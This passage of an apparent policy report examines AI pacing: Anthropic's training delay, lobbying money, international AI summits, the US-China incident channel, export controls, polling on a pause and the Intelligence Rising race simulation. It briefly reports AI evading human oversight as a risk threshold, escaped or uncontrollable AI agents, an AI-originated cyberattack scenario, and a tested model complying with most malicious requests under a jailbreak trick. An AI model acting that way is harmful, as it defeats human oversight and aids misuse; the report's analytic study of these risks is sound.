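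The timing of Anthropic's listing strengthened these suspicions. The company began trading on November 19 after raising $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay, and the shares closed 15.9 percent higher. The rise is weak evidence, because the stock was recovering from a fall the week before, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and funds tracking a global share index had to buy it that day, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic had also told buyers in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress and reduce its revenue, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted only a high price. However, OpenAI postponed its own listing, so waiting was possible.

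### Money for and against regulation

Political spending is easier to check than motives, because American campaign law requires much of it to be public. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million of that. He later cancelled a further donation that OpenAI researchers had criticised. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

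Brockman made his donations himself, not through OpenAI, but they went to a group fighting the kind of law OpenAI has since begun to support. Anthropic's $20 million fits its public position better, though it is only about 0.025% of what the company's listing raised.

Anthropic also says it helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws mostly require companies to publish their safety procedures and report incidents, which is a small burden for a large developer. Thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a different one as its real policy.

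### How to recognise a sincere request

A costly step is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that merely wanted a good reputation would not take it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to a company in contracts and recruits. A cynical company would then take a step that costs $200 million, but not one that costs $5 billion. Amodei says responsible practices help Anthropic hire people, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. This may spread good practices effectively, but it also means a company could adopt them for purely selfish reasons.

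Giving METR access led to public criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which a company seeking only publicity would have avoided. The six-week delay is harder to judge, because only Anthropic knows what it gave up. A delayed product would be more convincing than a delayed training run, because customers and competitors would notice it.

A company's support for a law means more when the law would hurt that company more than its competitors. Mandatory testing would be hardest on small developers. A waiting period that covered only models beyond the existing frontier would be hardest on the leader, because everyone else could catch up while it waited. If the final bill works that way, Anthropic deserves more credit for asking for a waiting period while many people thought it was ahead than a company that began asking only after it fell behind.

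OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's 14-day wait last only as long as each company chooses. Either company could also make its commitment harder to reverse by signing a contract with an outside body that set the length of the wait and imposed a penalty for cutting it short. If no rival were involved, such a contract would carry much less antitrust risk than a joint pause.

Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Before then, it could publish the standard it plans to use, and METR's staff inside the company could report whether Anthropic had met that standard when training began.

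## What governments have agreed and refused

Congress could order every American laboratory to slow down, but binding Chinese ones would take an agreement between governments. Some agreements set out principles for how states or developers should behave, and others create forums that commit governments to keep talking. A procedure goes further by telling officials what to do in a given situation, and a limit forbids something. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, governments agreed on many principles, several forums and the outline of one procedure for AI emergencies. They agreed on no limit on how capable AI may become or how fast companies may improve it.

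### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main result | Kind | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, England, November 2023 | A declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and a plan for more summits | Principle and forum | Nobody: 28 countries and the EU signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A promise to work out thresholds for severe risks, and a plan for a network of AI institutes | Principle and forum | China attended but did not sign |
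| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Principle | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, with voluntary projects | Principle | Neither of the two leading AI powers: the United States and China both signed |

Agreement between rivals peaked at Bletchley, where American and Chinese officials signed the same warning about the most capable models. The participants also backed a regular review of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, but the United States declined to endorse its second full edition in February 2026.

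Governments came closest to agreeing on a limit in Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without extra safeguards. Their examples included models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or evade human oversight. They meant to develop proposals before the Paris summit, but the French hosts chose a much broader agenda, and the summit produced no shared thresholds. Only the companies that made their own promise in Seoul went on to publish thresholds, and many of those were vague.

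The United States and Britain had different objections to the Paris statement, which both refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Both governments signed a declaration in New Delhi a year later, along with more than 80 others, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress because the declaration required very little. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

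Some binding rules exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents if they offer a model in the EU that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, wherever they are based. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The treaty protects human rights and democracy, and largely exempts national security. Neither the Act nor the treaty limits how capable AI systems can become or how fast they are developed.

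### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members test the same models and compare their results. Inspectors from different countries would need something like this to agree on what a test score means. The network can't block the release of a model, and in December 2025 its members dropped the word "safety" from its name.

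China does not belong to the network, but it has a counterpart, an association of existing Chinese research institutions formed in early 2025. The association could take part in technical exchanges if both governments allowed them.

The American institute is also small for the job. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British equivalent gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Trump administration has put "Super Intelligence" in the institute's name. If the United States and China agreed to compare testing methods, the institute would probably do much of the American work.

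### The United Nations and its rivals

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. The dialogue is open to every government but cannot make binding rules. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compared the panel to the IPCC and expected American opposition to keep UN efforts from achieving much. It quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which says too many international efforts have advocated "burdensome regulations", promoted vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or been influenced by Chinese companies.

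The Assembly adopted the plan for the panel without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel includes American and Chinese scientists, so officials in Beijing may trust its findings more than those of METR or the British institute.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. Its stated aims include helping poorer countries use AI and bringing national rules closer together. It would be another forum, and Washington has little reason to join it. Chinese officials say they also want the UN at the centre of AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeats this position in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while welcoming direct talks with the United States.

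The UN debates of September 2026 came two months after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought the calls for pacing were too weak. He wants every country to license AI systems and stop the development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially self-improvement.

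On September 21, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to submit to mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The appeal is a statement of principle with fairly detailed proposals, but it does not ask anyone to slow AI development.

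Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the appeal to keep AI under human control, as Stubb's office explained in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Several news reports wrongly said that 22 countries had signed. Two of the leaders were Finnish, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The United States and China did not sign. Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico. Stubb told Politico he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he was leaving other options open so nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 would take it up.

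On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, the group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. The compact would require that people be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, and that developers be open with governments and the public. Independent experts would oversee developers, and the technology would have to stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

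Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it is "highly uncertain". The institute also found no reliable evidence that present safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. Anthropic alone finished three new models between July and October 2026, so a text drafted now could be badly out of date by the time anyone signs it.

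The G20 has an advantage over the Finnish and Norwegian appeal because the United States and China are both members. But its declarations are not binding, and because it works by consensus, Trump could block the compact or agree only to a version as mild as what his government signed in New Delhi.

### What Washington and Beijing each announced

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Result on AI |
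|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Objections to American technology restrictions | Forum |
| Lima, November 16, 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Principle |
| Beijing, May 13 to 15, 2026 | Mostly trade, with Iran and North Korea | A long-term framework of "strategic stability" | No specific commitment in the American fact sheet |
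| Washington, September 24 and 25, 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel for "SI" | A dialogue and an incident channel for "AI" | Forum and an unfinished procedure |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | People must be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | AI must stay under human control | Principle, confirmed by both sides only in general terms |

The 2024 meeting in Geneva was the first between the American and Chinese governments devoted to AI. It ended without a joint statement, and each side used its own account to criticise the other. A more useful statement came that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a person, not an AI system, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the point in almost the same words. As far as outsiders know, neither had to give up an existing system. They did not agree on a way to verify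 compliance.

Expectations for Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 were mixed. Shortly before it, Kratsios had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two presidents agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* summarises the same document and lists new boards for trade and investment, aircraft orders and farm purchases, but nothing on AI. Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped to put AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The September agreement gives that view some support, though the break-in at Hugging Face may have contributed more to the agreement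 than the May meeting did.

The American and Chinese accounts of the September summit are close in substance. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) prints the American wording, under which the two countries will discuss risks and benefits in a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and handle incidents through a separate channel. China's foreign ministry announced both in an eight-point list. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Mint reported that the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, so it did not commit to using the term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

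Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared the channel, was much more specific. It named the cable route, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier, and it made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. The published American and Chinese wording of September 2026 contains no comparable detail and leaves open whether the channel covers AI used by armed forces and intelligence services, or only accidents at companies. Until officials settle these points, the channel is mostly a promise to create a procedure.

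Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, described the dialogue in more detail in a November 10 speech. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times. He had earlier mentioned possible protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Exchanging testing methods could help both countries without either giving up a model. But no federal law requires American companies to pass such tests, so Bessent could offer methods but could not promise that every company would use them.

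### The Shenzhen understanding

On November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a person involved.

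Some ships already carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. A rule about any military decision could forbid these guns, but a rule about launching major operations would not affect them. The narrower rule would also allow armies to let a drone choose its own target once a commander had ordered the attack. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a person had made a decision or had only approved what a machine recommended a few seconds earlier.

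The Chinese account is more general. In the official Xinhua version, relayed by the Communist Party newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. He does not mention military decisions there. As of November 20, the United States had not published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since his version fits with what Xi said in public and with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But in 2024 both governments put the commitment in writing. In February 2026, at a conference in Spain, both declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries supported.

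Reports that the two countries have agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI go further than any of these texts. The dialogue and the channel do not oblige developers to do anything, and exchanging ideas about tests does not create a test that every model must pass. The two presidents might have reached a private understanding on minimum standards, but companies can't follow it and neither government can publicly hold the other to it.

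### Refusals to slow down

Trump has rejected both international rules and a slower pace. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The day after Xi's visit ended, he said that the United States would not slow down, and a few days later he promised never to "stifle" AI. He said he did not want new guardrails because the United States was ahead, though he agreed to the incident channel.

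His administration's statements have been inconsistent, however. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, quotes Vice President Vance telling AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti takes the remark as a sign of growing support for a ban. That reading is generous, because Vance proposed no law and told the companies to judge for themselves what they were building. Still, his language was very different from what he had used in Paris 19 months earlier, when he dismissed worries about safety.

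Xi sounds more cautious than Trump. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts his insistence on human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of the danger. But Beijing has not accepted a slowdown either. The Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings contain no offer to limit training or delay models. CCTV's distinction between real threats and commercial competition suggests that Chinese officials suspect that some safety arguments serve American companies. The Chinese government had already opposed using technological monopolies and exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development in an October 2023 policy statement.

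Some of this reluctance is understandable, because an equal freeze would leave the United States ahead and commit China to staying behind. A limit set above both countries' present models would be easier for China to accept, because Chinese developers could keep catching up until they reached it. American officials would dislike such a limit for the same reason.

### Restraint combined with export controls

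Export controls make this disagreement harder to settle. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some of the Americans who most want to slow AI down also want tighter controls, which they see as part of the same plan.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, sets out the reasoning. It argues that compute is the main thing Chinese laboratories lack, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have stayed close anyway by exploiting gaps in the controls and by distilling American models. If the United States closed those gaps, democracies could hold a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In a close race, Anthropic argues, companies would release products without enough testing, and governments would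 hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would relieve that pressure and give the United States more influence in safety talks.

The length of the lead matters because it limits how long American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. Suppose they worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their full pace. The Americans would make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese 12, so the lead would shrink by six months. The average lead of seven months that Epoch AI found would fall to one month, a 12-month lead to six, and a 24-month lead to 18.

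Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results in the year before its paper. In tests by CAISI, a 2025 DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are reasonable grounds for worry about misuse, even though CAISI is an American government body. They also strengthen the case for showing Chinese developers how to test and protect their models, whatever happens to the chip trade.

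The argument's weak point is that no company has to use its lead for safety. A company that is 18 months ahead could slow down, or it could use its position to win customers and move further ahead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model when it believed it had a lead of several months. But it also benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors can't get chips, and no law would make it or OpenAI use the extra time carefully. Controls combined with a legal speed limit, which Amodei proposed later in the year, would answer this objection better than controls alone.

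The same policy looks like containment to Beijing. Anthropic writes that democracies must lead and that the Chinese Communist Party's prospects in AI are among the greatest threats to a good outcome. A Chinese official who reads this has little reason to treat an American proposal for mutual restraint as neutral, because it would come from people who openly want China to stay behind. Chinese leaders also have an economic reason to object. CSIS judges in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing, facing economic trouble at home, wants stable relations partly to head off new tariffs and export controls.

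Anthropic would answer that China is trying to catch up regardless, and that talks go best when the United States is well ahead. The second claim is hard to test. The two countries reached their September agreement when the American lead was somewhere between four and ten months, so a dialogue and a warning channel did not require a longer one. A longer lead might be necessary for a more demanding agreement, if China concluded that it could not win and would do better with a treaty. But it might equally convince Chinese leaders that they must catch up before they can safely sign anything.

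On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not legally buy at home by renting computing power in overseas data centres, one of the gaps Anthropic wanted closed. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with this competition. Xi avoided a public quarrel in Shenzhen but asked that disagreements be handled carefully so that they would not escalate.

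The timing may have been deliberate pressure or may have reflected a dispute inside the administration. Bessent's department and the Commerce Department had voiced different views on chip restrictions, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that Chinese officials saw these divisions as the reason for the new rules. If she is right, Beijing will find it hard to tell which part of the American government can keep a promise to ease the controls.

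The controls may also become less useful in bargaining. Nvidia's H200 is the best AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under an American licence, and Bessent told CNBC that they were ordering very few because China wants to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If so, access to American chips will remain valuable to Beijing for some time. If Chinese factories catch up sooner, the United States will have less to offer and will find it harder to count the chips that an agreement would have to cover.

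### Why governments have gone no further

Many officials think their country can win or at least catch up, so equal limits look like a bad deal to them. Bessent's estimate that China is many years behind in chips gives Washington a reason to keep going, and so does the much smaller gap between the two countries' models for Beijing. Both governments may also think they can manage accidents at home and need each other only for the rare one that crosses a border. The incident channel fits that view. An accident that one of them could not contain would do more to change it than another declaration.

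Mistrust affects even small steps. The US government accuses Chinese organisations of stealing AI models, and in November a scandal over Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang added to the suspicion. American intelligence officials suspected that a woman with whom he had an affair was spying for China. Beijing called the allegation a smear. An American official who proposed letting Chinese inspectors into a data centre would therefore be taking a serious political risk. VOA reported that Chris McGuire thought the September summit might already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, although he saw some value in talks as a way to build confidence.

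Talks can also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The trade truce between the two countries is due to expire on January 10, 2027, and a new tariff fight could easily interrupt the AI dialogue. Officials could protect the incident channel by agreeing in advance to keep it open during disputes, since that is when a false accusation would be most dangerous.

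The Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 US elections, and the analyst William Yang expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter controls on chip sales. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban on superintelligence and a matching international agreement. A formal treaty would need two thirds of the Senate, so it would need support from both parties. Trump can make informal arrangements by himself, and he told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. However, his successor could drop any such arrangements in January 2029.

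Xi faces no election and could commit his government more quickly. But Chinese researchers and citizens who want a slower pace have few safe ways to press for it in public, so a campaign like the American employees' letter would be much harder to organise there. Foreigners also have few ways to tell how much support a promise from Xi has among those below him.

Smaller countries have little say in any of this, though an escaped agent or an engineered virus could reach them as easily as it could reach the United States. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Burnham's choice of the G20 would leave most of those countries out again. Only five of the 20 countries in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal are full members of the G20, although the EU and the African Union also have seats.

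Some of the excluded countries have more leverage than their size suggests. The Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all signed the appeal, which called for mandatory testing. The Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, and the other two host large data centres. These governments could require incident reports or outside testing from any AI company that wanted their machines or electricity, without waiting for the United States and China. They would risk losing business to less demanding countries, and the United States could retaliate. But requiring tests at the data centres on their own soil would show how committed they are to the appeal.

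## Opinion surveys and simulation games

Most Americans want AI to slow down, and most also want the United States to compete with China. How pollsters ask the question greatly affects which preference looks stronger. Players in simulation games have to choose between the two, and they have rarely chosen restraint.

### How many Americans want a pause

The most solid recent figure on US opinion about the pace of AI comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It surveyed 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The share who said "too quickly" was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

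People who dislike the pace of AI development may still oppose a pause. Support for a pause ranges from 30 to 67 percent in four polls. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports the 67 percent figure. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, found nearly as much support. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey that found less. The 30 percent figure is from a Quinnipiac University poll, as reported in Arabic in elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

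| Poll | US adults and dates | What they could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509, July 30 to August 4, 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000, September 29 to October 5, 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven, alongside other policies | Just under two thirds in favour |
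| Politico | 2,064, September 13 to 15, 2026 | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | Pause until safety can be assessed, slow down, keep the same pace or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% speed up |

Quinnipiac also offered the milder option of a slowdown, which many people chose, so these numbers don't show that Americans turned against a pause within a year. In total, 77 percent wanted either a pause or a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, likewise found that people wanted to slow AI down but that very few wanted to stop it completely.

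Smaller changes in wording seem to matter too. After the pause letter of March 2023, YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause, depending on the version of the question. Support was 51 percent in another survey, whose similar question left out how many technology leaders had signed and mentioned that others disagreed. But one of YouGov's versions also mentioned opposition and still found 60 percent support, so mentioning opposition probably doesn't explain the gap by itself.

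The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, so the wording of its poll matters. Before answering questions about "superhuman AI", respondents read that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that supporters expected many benefits. They then rated benefits and harms, including human extinction, as reasons for or against developing it. This is more balanced than a typical campaign poll, but it prompts respondents to think about extinction, which they may not do when they vote.

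Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasizes strong regulation, which nearly three quarters of respondents supported. Only 30 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, though 64 percent thought it should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Some answers were inconsistent. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular policy, yet 52 percent supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

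### What happens when the question mentions China

In the same poll, about 60 percent thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop advanced AI. Politico asked people more directly about the conflict between safety and competition. It found that 63 percent saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

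Quinnipiac found that 81 percent of respondents would put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, while 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. If everyone answered both questions, at least half held both views. CBS found the same combination, with most people in its survey thinking the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In AP-NORC's survey, under half of respondents rated competition with China as extremely or very important, while about eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

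People who want both a slowdown and an American lead may expect China to slow down too, but these polls provide little evidence of this. Verasight's question mentions no other country, and Politico's mentions a risk of falling behind, which implies that other countries would continue. Pollsters could test this better by asking half the sample about a slowdown by America alone and the other half about one that China had also accepted and that inspectors could check. If support were much higher in the second group, fear of China would explain much of the opposition.

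A survey question about an international AI agreement should also mention what a country would give up by joining. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that asks whether a country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Allowing foreign inspectors into data centres would reduce it, and people who like the idea of an agreement might like it less once they heard about the inspectors.

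### AI researchers and people in other countries

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what speed of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. So researchers disagreed about whether slowing down was desirable even when no rival would gain an advantage. Their views may have changed since then, especially after the Hugging Face break-in, but we can't tell from the employees' letter of 2026 because its signatories were self-selected.

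Nobody seems to have asked large groups of American and Chinese experts the same questions about an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends asking both groups which risks they believe in and which remedies they find promising. According to the paper, many of the answers would probably contradict each other at present, but the survey could reveal unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries.

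Evidence on public opinion in China is thin too. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Respondents were "conditionally permissive" overall. People who saw AI as beneficial were more supportive, but surprisingly, so were people who saw greater risks in it. Perhaps some of them wanted their own army to have a dangerous technology before an enemy did. Given this result, frightening people about AI may not make them favour restraint.

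### How people react to a deal with an adversary

The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) tested arguments about an AI arms race in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some respondents read that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and others read that a race could cause catastrophic accidents. Those who read about accidents agreed more with cooperating with China than with spending more on military AI. Other groups agreed with the two policies about equally. The messages had modest effects, and few respondents could have had today's systems in mind.

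Experiments on older disputes suggest that people's feelings about an adversary affect how they judge the terms of an agreement. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in California about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. These results are a reason to let a third country or a group of scientists publish the first draft of an AI agreement.

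The effect of hostile language is less well documented. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci objects to Dario Amodei calling China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" while proposing to work with it. Falcucci cites an unnamed study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. That fits the Gorbachev result, but Amodei also has to persuade people who would dismiss him as naive if he left out the criticism.

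Public opinion may also depend on who makes the offer. In a 2019 experiment on a hypothetical dispute with China, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were more accepting of conciliation from a hawkish president than from a dovish one. Donald Trump might therefore find it easier to win public support for an AI agreement than a president known for favouring cooperation would.

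### How an AI race game works

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

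A turn represents about two years. Each team negotiates with the others and then chooses up to two policy actions, such as offering a treaty or launching a cyberattack. It also divides its research effort among technologies on a chart, where basic advances unlock more powerful systems. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some of their own choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

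The most advanced technology on the chart is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Several teams often reach it in the final turn. Each then rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and the odds are better if the players have invested in safety research. The story ends badly if even one system is unsafe.

If the teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it will comply. Cheating is easier if the teams put little effort into verification.

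### When players agreed and what broke the agreements

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact number. Players often broke these agreements. Cooperation within a country was easier. By the middle of a game, American companies might set up a joint safety organisation, and the Chinese company usually acted as an arm of its government.

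The teams playing the United States and China often began serious talks only near the end of the game, when one side was about to win. They rarely found terms that satisfied both, and when they rushed into an agreement, one team often broke it and the game ended in a cyber or military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think early trust-building and strict verification gave players the best chance of a good outcome. They also came to believe that each government had to assure the other that its political system would survive, because the losing side often attacked when it feared the winner would dominate it permanently.

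American elections broke trust as well. The rules include a presidential election every two turns, and a new president from the other party often dropped the previous strategy. A change from a Democrat to a Republican was usually the most disruptive, though this partly reflects how the players imagined Republicans.

Hacking could also upset the balance late in a game. A team that had neglected security might lose its lead when a rival stole its best AI model.

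In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. Some games included a pause earlier, before AI reached that level, and those games often went better.

### How much the games can prove

Some of these results follow from the design. The rules let companies race ahead unless governments act early, so governments would be expected to fall behind, as they usually did. The designers also made simulated AI progress faster than they expected real progress to be, although they later found the speed surprisingly realistic.

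The game's ending probably encourages cheating too. Unlike real governments, players have a scheduled final turn, and they know that a team that breaks a treaty on that turn will escape the later punishment that sustains restraint in repeated games.

The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, and five sessions took place at conferences of effective altruists, a community unusually worried about AI. Players often portrayed China as more consistent about safety than the United States, but their portrayals are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

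Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, and the findings rest largely on the memories of three people who had helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. The patterns are useful for spotting problems in a draft treaty, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a real one is to fail.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and used them to work out a plausible story rather than to measure how often players cooperate. In a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, players acting as senior American officials had to respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government or an AI system acting alone.

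### Why respondents and players behave differently

Poll respondents give up nothing by saying they support a pause. Players in the simulation could lose to a rival in the same room, and that was enough to make people who had talked about safety all afternoon deploy anyway. The Politico poll falls between these two cases because respondents had to imagine being overtaken, and support for slowing down was no longer clear.

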